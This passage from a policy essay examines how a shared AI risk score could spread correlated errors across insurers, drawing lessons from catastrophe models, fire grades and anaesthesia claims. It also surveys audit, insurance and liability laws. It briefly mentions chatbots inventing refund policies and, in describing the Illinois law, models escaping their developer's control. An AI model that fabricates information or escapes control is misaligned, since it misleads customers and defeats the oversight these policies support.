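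If all ten insurers use one measure with the same 20 percent error, none of them wins the customer by underestimating the risk, but the error no longer cancels out. The chance that every insurer is at least 20 percent too low is about one in six, compared with about one in 1,300 for the average of ten independent estimates.

Real insurers would probably fall in between, sharing some data and methods. The formula given earlier for correlated losses also gives the standard error of their average estimate. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the lowest estimate is too low by 1.54 × 20% × √(1 − ρ).

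| Correlation between errors | Standard error of the average | How far the lowest estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 22% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A shared error matters most when it affects a whole portfolio in the same way. If the measure overstates some agents' risk and understates others', an insurer with many customers will still collect about the right amount in total. But it will collect too little if the measure understates how often courts hold companies liable for their agents. A shared measure might also be more accurate than any insurer's own estimate, because it can use everyone's data. If that cut the typical error from 20 percent to 10 percent, the chance of being at least 20 percent too low would fall from one in six to about one in 44.

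### When a better algorithm gives worse results

A shared measure can leave a group worse off even when it is more accurate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

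If both firms use the algorithm, the one that chooses later gets the algorithm's runner-up. If it used its own evaluator, it would get a fresh look at the pool and might find a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people in total without it. The proof needs two conditions:

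- When two independent rankings put different candidates at the top, each ranking's top candidate is still better on average than its runner-up.
- The firm that chooses later does better if the other firm used a less accurate ranking.

The loss can be small. It was about 4 percent in an example with three candidates and almost nothing in one with three firms. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. Under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. The theorem therefore shows only that a better shared algorithm can do harm.

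Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the harm is limited. When firms each choose their own source of advice, the people they hire are worth, in total, at least half of what the best possible choice of sources would achieve. If earlier firms have already hired enough of the people whom the best sources would select to make up half the best total, the limit holds. Otherwise, the people still available from that group are worth more than half the total, and firms could do at least that well by switching sources. Since no firm wants to switch, they must already be doing that well. The result holds for any number of firms, but only if each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If sources are badly biased, there is no limit on the loss.

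This theory applies better to how insurers choose customers than to how they set prices. If every insurer uses the same score, a careful company that the score underrates will be refused everywhere, whereas if insurers used separate methods, some might accept it. The exception for biased advice is worrying because an AI score could easily favour companies with good paperwork over companies with reliable agents.

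### Hurricane Andrew and the spread of catastrophe models

Catastrophe models are the closest case in insurance. They simulate thousands of possible storms or earthquakes and estimate the damage to insured buildings. AIR, the company that built the first such model, had only about 30 clients before Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992, as its founder Karen Clark recalls in Johnson (2017), *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew*.

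Before Hurricane Andrew, the industry thought that no hurricane on the coast would cost it more than $7 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are insurers prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). As Andrew came ashore, the first hurricane model projected that losses could exceed $13 billion. Insurers eventually paid $15 billion. Insurers were therefore making the same large error before they adopted a common model, and the model's projection was much closer to the actual losses.

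AIR Worldwide recounts that after Hurricane Andrew, rating agencies and policymakers required insurers to report estimates of their catastrophe losses. A few vendors came to supply most of the catastrophe models. Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2002) cites a 1999 estimate that one of them, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), had half the market.

Bermuda, a centre for reinsurance, has the best public figures on who uses which model. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) reproduces surveys by the regulator, the Bermuda Monetary Authority, in which the share of insurers relying on a single vendor's model rose from 39 percent in 2011 to 59 percent in 2017, while the share using three vendors fell from 21 percent to zero. Insurers there also use their own models, according to the regulator's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025). But The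 Royal Gazette reports that two vendors still dominate, and that the regulator warned an underestimate in vendor models could affect the whole industry's capital.

### One revision in 2011

In February 2011, RMS released version 11 of its US hurricane model. The Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission (2011) heard that this was the first major revision in eight years. RMS had analysed billions of dollars in claims and concluded that hurricanes did more damage inland than it had previously modelled. An executive quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *RMS cat model revision ignites a windstorm* (2011) said, "Basically, this makes Ohio a coastal state." The table combines that article's figures with those in *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (2011) by Nakada, an RMS executive.

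| What changed | By how much |
|---|---|
| Losses estimated for insurers' portfolios | Up 20 to 100 percent |
| Industry loss expected once in 100 years | Up about 50 percent |
| Expected loss on hurricane catastrophe bonds | Roughly doubled |
| Ratings of those bonds | 12 downgrades |
| Reinsurance rates for large US property insurers, mid-2011 | Up 10 percent or more |
| Market prices of hurricane catastrophe bonds | Little change |

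If RMS's version 11 was right, some insurers had been planning for half of their real hurricane risk. AIR, another vendor, also made large changes. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter reported that AIR's 2010 revision changed its clients' estimated average annual losses by anything from a 21 percent fall to a 62 percent rise.

Prices moved much less than the estimates. PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 impact on Jan. 1 renewal rates* (2012) reports that version 11 affected contracts renewed in January 2012 less than many expected, and that the increase in reinsurance rates also followed heavy catastrophe losses and weak investment returns. Before the revision, investors in catastrophe bonds typically wanted a basic market rate plus 5 percent plus twice the expected loss. For a bond with an expected loss of 1 percent, that meant 7 percent above the market rate. Version 11 raised the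 expected loss to about 2 percent, which implied 9 percent under the old rule, but investors still accepted about 7 percent.

Nakada suggests that investors trusted the models to rank bonds but used something else, perhaps caution, to decide how much interest to demand. The old price also included a cushion big enough to absorb the revision. RMS had an interest in presenting its new model as manageable, but the bond prices support this explanation. A shared error does less damage when people don't rely too heavily on a measure's exact numbers.

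Heinrich and colleagues simulated what happens when insurers share the same error. The insurers used one, two, three or four risk models between them. The models were equally accurate, but each underestimated catastrophes in a different region. The researchers ran every setting through the same 400 simulated histories of catastrophes. The table counts the occasions when more than a tenth of firms failed.

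| | Normal safety margin | Half the safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| One risk model | 4,212 | 22,486 |
| Four risk models | 1,561 | 10,323 |

Using four models instead of one cut these mass failures by almost two-thirds. But insurers with one model and a normal margin did much better than insurers with four models and half the margin, so extra capital can partly make up for a lack of variety. Heinrich and colleagues describe an "entirely hypothetical world", not a forecast. They also made all the models equally accurate, which leaves out the main reason for insurers to share one, that it is more accurate than the others. MS Amlin, an insurer, funded the work.

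### How an error becomes hard to remove

Correcting the hurricane model that preceded version 11 was expensive partly because insurers used such models for so many decisions. According to the Louisiana commission's minutes, these included decisions about capital, reinsurance, premiums and underwriting, so a revision could disrupt all of them at once.

The correction also caused problems for RMS's customers. S&P put 17 catastrophe bonds on watch for a possible downgrade because of the new model (Insurance Journal, *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model*, 2011). Rating agencies applied the update only to bonds that RMS had originally modelled, so two identical bonds could have different ratings. Many companies that relied on RMS chose not to issue bonds that season. AIR's chief executive used the disruption to promote the company's own product, arguing that a robust model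 "should not require dramatic updates", according to slides by Guy Carpenter (2012). A vendor that finds a large error may therefore lose business by fixing it.

An AI risk score could become just as hard to change. If regulators used it to set capital requirements, as they did with mortgage ratings, a correction might force many insurers to raise money at the same time, which would give regulators a reason to delay. A hospital's contract might require its software supplier to keep a B grade for three years, so a stricter scale could put the supplier in breach. If courts accepted the grade as evidence of reasonable care, companies would have less reason to take precautions that didn't count toward it. Insurers would also have to rebuild software that used the score to produce quotes. People would have understandable reasons to want a stable score in each case, but together those reasons could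 keep a bad measure in use for years.

Missing data can also hide the error. Insurers that accept a dangerous agent because of a high score will eventually see its claims, but if they reject a safe agent because of a low score, they will never learn that it was safe. Suppose they refuse all agents with a D because they expect 6 percent of them to cause a claim each year, when the true figure is 2 percent. An insurer could test this by covering 100 of them for a year with low limits. On average, about two would cause a claim, and if the true rate were 6 percent, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be only about 6 percent. When insurers use different scores, some of this evidence appears without a deliberate test, because one insurer accepts customers that another has refused.

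### What a common scale makes visible

The best argument for standardising early is that it makes errors easier to find. Suppose each of the ten insurers covers 100 agents with a B grade and expects 2 percent of them to cause a claim in a year, but the true rate is 4 percent. Each insurer sees about four claims instead of two. Luck alone would produce at least that many about one time in seven, so no insurer has good reason to change its prices. If a B means the same thing to all ten and they pool their results, they see about 40 claims instead of 20. Luck would produce a gap that large less than one time in 10,000.

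A common scale spreads an error to every insurer but may let them find it within a year. With ten private scales, each insurer would need about ten years to collect as much evidence, and the agents would have changed completely by then. Insurers could still get much of the benefit of faster detection without relying on one score. If they recorded losses in the same way, they could give every agent several scores and check which one best predicted the losses.

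Fire-protection grades are the most favourable example of a common scale. After a fire destroyed more than 70 blocks of Baltimore in 1904, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association, sent engineers to inspect cities. Crawford and Goh (2025), in *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management*, report that 43 of the inspected cities together spent $5 million on their fire defences within 18 months of the first report in 1906. St. Louis had carried out 55 percent of the board's recommendations within a year. The cities made these improvements before the board adopted its *Standard schedule for grading cities and towns of the United States* (1916), so inspection and specific advice may have mattered more than the grade.

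The Insurance Services Office (ISO) now converts the point scores described earlier into grades from 1 (best) to 10. Virtually all US property insurers use these grades, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Verisk, which owns ISO. ISO's *How prepared is your local fire department* reports that fire losses per $1,000 of insured property are at least twice as high in communities with the worst grades as in those with the best.

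A seller's own comparison of the two ends of its scale is limited evidence. *Fire Protection Classifications for Homeowners Insurance*, by VonSeggern, Feldmeier and colleagues, provides a better test by comparing the grades with home insurance losses in Michigan in the 1990s. The grades separated towns with good protection from those with little or none. But among classes 3 to 6, which covered most of the larger towns, a worse grade was not associated with higher losses. The data cover only one state, but they suggest that the scale was more finely divided than the evidence justified.

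Insurers seem to allow for this. Causey explains in *Fire ratings affect homeowners’ insurance premiums* that moving from class 10 to 9 can save a homeowner a lot, while moving from 6 to 5 usually makes little difference. The actuaries in Michigan could find the problem because every town had a grade on the same scale, as the argument for early standardisation predicts.

Grades for building codes have some independent support too. ISO scores how well communities adopt and enforce up-to-date codes. Czajkowski and Simmons, in *Convective Storm Vulnerability*, compared these scores with hail claims in Missouri from 2008 to 2010 and found less damage where the scores were better. The reduction in Missouri averaged 10 to 20 percent, according to *Demonstrating the Intensive Benefit to the Local Implementation*, a later study of Florida. Trout and colleagues cite a benefit of $11 for every $1 spent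 on adopting modern building codes, but that figure doesn't measure the benefit of grading communities.

It is harder to show that grading reduced fires. Crawford and Goh report that fires affected 54 percent fewer American homes in 2023 than in 1980, and credit much of the fall to codes and standards that began with insurers. But over those years smoke alarms also became more common and people smoked less. The evidence that grades help insurers predict losses is stronger than the evidence that grades prevent losses.

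The schedule was also slow to change. In the 1990s towns still earned points for the number of phone lines into their dispatch centre, and ISO didn't remove this item until a revision filed in December 2012. By then ISO had used the schedule for more than 30 years. It promised to revise the schedule every three to five years and to collect data on how each item relates to fire losses. Fire engines and water mains change slowly enough that an outdated schedule could still be useful, but an AI score that was 15 years out of date would be worthless.

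### Keeping a measure correctable

Once insurers and raters agree on one definition of a loss, insurers can let several raters compete and see whose scores best predicted losses. This is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it gives insurers comparable results without making them all depend on one method.

Using several raters helps only if their errors differ. If two raters each have an error of 20 percent and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, averaging reduces the error only to 19 percent. AI raters could easily have this problem. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* points out that using several vendors doesn't remove an error in a foundation model they all rely on. For example, such a model might mistake a threat of legal action for a lawsuit already filed. The paper suggests comparing the shared model's predictions with those of separately trained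 models while keeping everything else the same.

Insurers also need a fixed rule for combining scores. After version 11 raised the estimates for RMS's bonds, S&P apparently asked AIR for a second opinion on some of them, but RMS received no such request about bonds that AIR had modelled. If people seek a second opinion only after bad news, the combined estimate will tend to be too low.

Version numbers take almost no effort to include at the start and are hard to add later. A contract that requires "grade B under version 3" still has a clear meaning after version 4 appears. The rater could publish both versions for a year so that insurers can tell a change in an agent from a change in the scale. Rating agencies can also give insurers time to adjust. In 2011, A.M. Best seemed to care more about how an insurer planned to manage the new hurricane estimates than about the size of the change.

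Expiry dates would stop corrections from piling up for eight years. Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022) argues for faster and more frequent updates, but notes that insurers have disliked large changes without enough explanation. AI measures will need more frequent updates than hurricane models, but quarterly changes like those to AIUC-1 spread the claims over too many versions. Yearly updates, which match the usual policy length, seem a reasonable compromise. But if no replacement is ready when a version expires, regulators will probably extend the old one.

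Published ranges make it harder to treat an estimate as exact. With a standard error of 20 percent, an estimate of $200,000 has a 95 percent range of about $122,000 to $278,000. An insurer with enough capital for the top of that range could absorb a 39 percent increase, but not a doubling like the one in some portfolios in 2011. A range usually allows only for errors the rater has thought of, so insurers still need a safety margin beyond it.

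Scheduled checks against claims are the most demanding safeguard, but without them nobody knows whether the others are working. To use the results, VonSeggern and colleagues propose combining a town's own fire losses with the state average. They divide the town's number of fire claims by 683 and take the square root to get the weight on its own record, up to a maximum of one. A town with 171 claims gets half its estimate from its own record, and a town with 683 gets all of it. An AI insurer could likewise start with a score and rely on it less as claims arrive, though it would have to discount claims from older versions of an agent.

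Someone other than the seller of the score should do these checks, and insurers should be free to depart from the score when their own evidence is better. Lloyd's' *Validation of External Cat Models* shows how an insurer can examine a vendor's model, using version 11 as its worked example. Regulators should be the last to rely on an AI score. If a few insurers misprice their policies because of a bad score, they can stop using it the next year, but a capital rule based on the same score would make it much harder for the whole industry to stop.

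## Laws and shared data that could enlarge the market

Governments can enlarge the markets for AI audits and insurance before anyone has a reliable risk score. They can make companies report losses, require audits or insurance, give certified companies an advantage in court, or buy only from companies that have passed an audit. These measures address different reasons the markets are small, and some would also supply data for a better score.

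### Pooled claims and incident reports

Trout and colleagues want insurers and reinsurers to build a shared incident database, as cyber insurers eventually did, and to agree on how to classify incidents. They also suggest that insurers could refuse to settle a major claim without a structured technical report on its cause.

Insurers need a common format because they can't combine records that classify or measure losses differently. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, one insurer might file the claim under "hallucination" and another under "professional error", while a third records only what it paid after the deductible. A useful record would give the full loss, the model version, the safeguards in use and any earlier audit findings. It would also show how much the model was used, so that insurers could calculate a failure rate.

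Trout and colleagues cite the precedent of the Closed Claims Project, which the American Society of Anesthesiologists began in the mid-1980s. Anaesthesiologists read insurers' files on finished malpractice cases and recorded each one on a standard form. Among the first 900 or so claims, they found 14 healthy patients whose hearts had stopped unexpectedly during spinal anaesthesia. A single hospital would probably never have seen enough of these cases to notice a pattern. Trout and colleagues credit the project with best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply while making insurance more available.

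According to commonly cited figures published in 1999 by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, anaesthesia deaths fell from about two per 10,000 patients in the early 1980s to one per 200,000–300,000 by the late 1990s, a 40- to 60-fold improvement. Anaesthesiologists' malpractice premiums also fell, after adjusting for inflation, between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s.

The improvement may have been much smaller, though, and not all of it was due to the project. In 2002 the anaesthesiologist Robert Lagasse estimated that anaesthesia still contributed to about one death per 13,000 operations, which would be less than a threefold improvement. The lowest estimates seem to come from studies of fairly healthy patients. The profession also adopted national monitoring standards in 1986, before the project had published much. In 2006 Frederick Cheney, who had led the project, and colleagues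 examined its claims from 1975 to 2000. They found that the share involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen, but that this seemed unrelated to the spread of the new monitors. Premiums also depend on courts and on insurers' investment returns. The project is therefore good evidence that pooled claims reveal dangers, but much weaker evidence that pooling them lowers premiums.

AI also changes faster than anaesthesia. Trout and colleagues argue that an insurer's private data will soon lose its value, which should make the insurer more willing to share it. But the pooled data would go out of date just as quickly, except perhaps data on the cost of claims.

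Claims files leave out uninsured losses and near misses. For severe incidents, Trout and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure, similar to the US rules on cyberattacks against listed companies. For other incidents, they propose a voluntary, anonymised database at NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity makes a company less afraid that its report will be used in a lawsuit, but it also stops insurers from matching the report to an audit or a claim.

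California, New York and Illinois already have laws on incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws apply to developers of frontier models, so insurers won't learn from them how often an airline's AI agent invents a refund policy.

Before anything has gone wrong, insurers can also report how much they could lose. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes copying the US terrorism insurance programme's yearly data call, which combines underwriting with a kind of war-gaming. A regulator could ask every insurer what it would owe if a leading foundation model gave wrong answers for a week. The estimates would be rough, but they would give direct information about accumulation risk, which is hardly visible in claims from ordinary years.

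*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy measures for the United States and puts a database first. Allen, who works at the think tank CSIS, wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. Putting the database first makes sense even for someone who cares more about safety, because both aims depend on insurers knowing what failures cost.

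### Which laws require an independent audit

Most laws passed so far require AI developers to disclose what they do, but few require an independent party to check it. The table shows the position in December 2026, or at the latest date given.

| Law or proposal | Independent audit? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, developers publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | Enacted |
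| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Enacted, audits start in January 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary, but auditors will have to register | Enacted, registration required from 2029 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Companies mostly assess themselves | Due in August 2026, with a delay to December 2027 under negotiation in the spring |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions | Voluntary, published in 2025 |
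| US FRONTIER Act | Yes | A bill |
| Amodei's principles | Yes, plus evaluators inside the company | An outline |

Sources disagree about whether New York requires audits. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that a New York developer needs a single audit once it becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The law firm Cooley (2026), which compared the statutes, finds no audit requirement in New York or California, and it is the better guide to what a statute requires. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, mentions that New York initially passed a rule similar to Illinois's, which may explain the confusion.

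AI Central's *The coverage gap*, published earlier in the year, reports the delay in Europe. The code of practice goes further than the rules for high-risk uses by asking signatories to bring in independent evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The second exception could matter a great deal while there are few evaluators.

Illinois has gone furthest. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon or that escapes its developer's control. An independent auditor then checks whether the developer has followed its framework.

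This creates demand for a very small number of audits, even without a common price for model risk. If ten developers each paid $1 million a year (figures invented for illustration), auditors would earn $10 million a year. That could support a few specialised firms, whose work could eventually make audits of downstream products more credible, but it would not lead the airline to audit its refund agent.

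TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that Illinois would make private companies reach highly subjective judgements about safety without clear national standards. Checking a company against its own promises avoids part of this problem, but a company that promises little can then pass easily. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks they graded did well at defining how much risk the company would accept. An insurer should therefore read the framework as well as the audit report. AEI defends disclosure as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair argument against fixing test methods in law, but a weaker one against having someone check that the disclosures are true.

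Congress may yet replace the state rules. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, supports the FRONTIER Act as a step forward but argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen. Insurers investigating a claim have the same problem as auditors, because neither can examine logs that were never kept.

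Anthropic's proposals have become stricter over the year. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for each frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. In October, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that the company had presented its own draft bill. Its chief executive then set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully improving itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

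Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with some. They address the access problem more directly than a yearly audit does, because they can see how the company behaves between audits. But they might grow sympathetic to the people they work beside, so someone else would still need to check their findings. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Leading developers can afford outside evaluators more easily than new competitors can, though size-based thresholds would reduce that advantage.

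### A duty to insure

Lawmakers could also require developers to carry insurance. The main argument is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $20 million, so it has too little reason to reduce the risk or insure against it.

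Requiring developers to buy insurance would create demand immediately, but insurers might refuse to sell if they couldn't estimate the risk, which would in effect let them block development. If lawmakers avoided this by accepting a small policy, say $50 million, the insurer would have little reason to care about losses above that amount. Compulsory insurance depends more than any other measure considered here on someone being able to price the risk. A mutual owned by the developers could avoid part of the problem by collecting more from its members after a loss.

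A milder option is for regulators to make insurers say what they cover. Trout and colleagues suggest that British regulators and Lloyd's could set a date for ending silent AI coverage, as Lloyd's did for cyber risks. Customers would then know whether they needed a separate policy, and insurers would start to record AI losses separately. Some customers would lose protection they have now, at least until they could buy it elsewhere.

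### Protection in court for certified companies

California considered using liability law to make certification attractive. An early version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product later injured someone or damaged property, the court would have applied a "rebuttable presumption" that its developer had exercised reasonable care. To win, the plaintiff would have needed enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

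Such protection could easily be worth more than an insurance discount. Suppose a developer's product has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $10 million in harm, and the victims win in court one time in five. The developer would pay an average of $200,000 a year. If certification cut the victims' chance of winning to one in ten, the developer would save $100,000 a year, as much as the audit costs in the earlier examples. The table shows how the quality of the standard affects who gains. All the figures are invented.

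| Expected amount per year | No certificate | Strong standard that halves accidents | Weak standard that prevents none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Paid by the developer | $200,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Left with the victims | $800,000 | $450,000 | $900,000 |

With these numbers, victims are better off only if the standard prevents more than 11 percent of accidents. The presumption also gives the developer less reason to do more than the standard requires. A further precaution that costs $75,000 and halves accidents would save an uncertified developer $100,000 in damages but a developer certified under the weak standard only $50,000, so only the uncertified developer would gain by buying it.

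Claims can also mislead anyone who uses them to measure risk. Under the weak standard, payments by certified companies fall by half even though they cause just as many accidents. An insurer would be right to halve their premiums, but a regulator looking at the claims could wrongly conclude that the standard had made AI safer.

The version California enacted in September omits the presumption. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes it as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems and models. By January 2028, a state agency must take steps to select and regulate these organisations and hold working groups on standards. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered people may not carry out audits for compliance with state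 law.

Courts may still take some account of audits. According to the Business Software Alliance (2026), which analysed the bill two weeks before the governor signed it, an audit that follows an "identified" standard is relevant in a lawsuit over harm from AI. The trade association objected that the bill doesn't specify who identifies a standard or how, and that companies might feel forced to buy supposedly voluntary audits to defend themselves. That pressure would help auditors find customers, but it is only a good thing if the audits are informative, and the association also complained that the bill sets few objective qualifications for auditors. The association's members have an interest in avoiding audits, though OpenAI, which is listed as a member, supported both laws.

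Virginia is moving more slowly. It has asked a legislative commission to recommend how to license verification organisations, and Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower protection, for good-faith researchers and auditors instead of developers. Auditors would have to follow established best practices to qualify, and victims should still have someone to sue. This would make outside testing less risky for the tester without giving a court reason to think the tested product was safe.

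### Better auditors and a large customer

Governments can also try to reduce buyers' doubts about auditors. The UK government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting whole firms. It decided to start with individuals. A consortium will draft a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills that auditors need and list the information that different kinds of audit require. Professional certification or registration could follow, perhaps beginning with AI auditing because it is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

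The government rejected accreditation for now because firms' services differ so much that it would be hard to write requirements for all of them. It also worried that certifying audit processes could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist, and would make it harder for firms to update their methods. It cites a report that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, and putting a quality mark on a bad metric would be worse than having no mark at all.

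California has taken almost the opposite approach by designating organisations while their methods are still developing. The Business Software Alliance would rather build on national and international accreditation, but the UK's experience suggests that accreditation isn't ready either. Training seems the safer first step, though its effect will probably be modest. Gujarat's pollution auditors were certified too, and that did little to stop false reports. Training also does little to make two auditors' results comparable. The UK's £11 million innovation fund could help with that if it paid several firms to test the same systems and publish how much their results differed.

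Supervision deals more directly with the incentive to file false reports. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that supervises auditors of US listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards. Congress created the accounting board after the Enron scandal because reputation hadn't been enough to discipline auditors. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a reputation to lose and approved Enron's books anyway. Transparency Coalition, however, cites the firm's later collapse as a sign that reputation does discipline auditors.

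Public purchasing may be the quickest way to create demand, because a government can set conditions for its own suppliers without waiting for a general law. Brundage and colleagues want public contracts to require audits, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want governments to require frontier AI companies to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. California already requires AI vendors seeking state contracts to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

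The cost would fall hardest on small suppliers. At a 10 percent profit margin, a $200,000 contract earns $20,000, which would not cover a $100,000 audit. Governments could limit the requirement to large or dangerous uses, or accept one audit for many contracts.

### What has to come before a common measure

These measures differ in whether they need a common risk measure and in what they would contribute to one.

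| Measure | Does it need a common risk measure first? | What data would it produce? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled claims | No, only a shared definition of a loss | Cost of claims, and their frequency if insurers also record use |
| Reports of severe incidents | No | Causes of rare losses, but not their rate |
| Yearly scenario exercise | No, only shared scenarios | Possible losses across many policyholders |
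| Audits on the Illinois model | No | Findings that are hard to compare, since each company writes its own framework |
| Training and supervision of auditors | No | More reliable audit findings |
| Audits for public contracts | No | Comparable test results, if the contracts require the same tests |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, or at least a defensible price | Claims |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Yes, or other proof that the standard reduces harm | Claims that understate the harm |

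The steps that need the least agreement could begin at once, but they won't automatically produce a measure of risk. The Illinois audits will cover the companies that build foundation models, whereas most insurance claims will probably come from businesses that use them. If an incident record doesn't name the model version and the audits it had passed, nobody will be able to connect the claims to the audits. Adding those fields to a claims form now would cost very little, and insurers couldn't easily reconstruct the information later.
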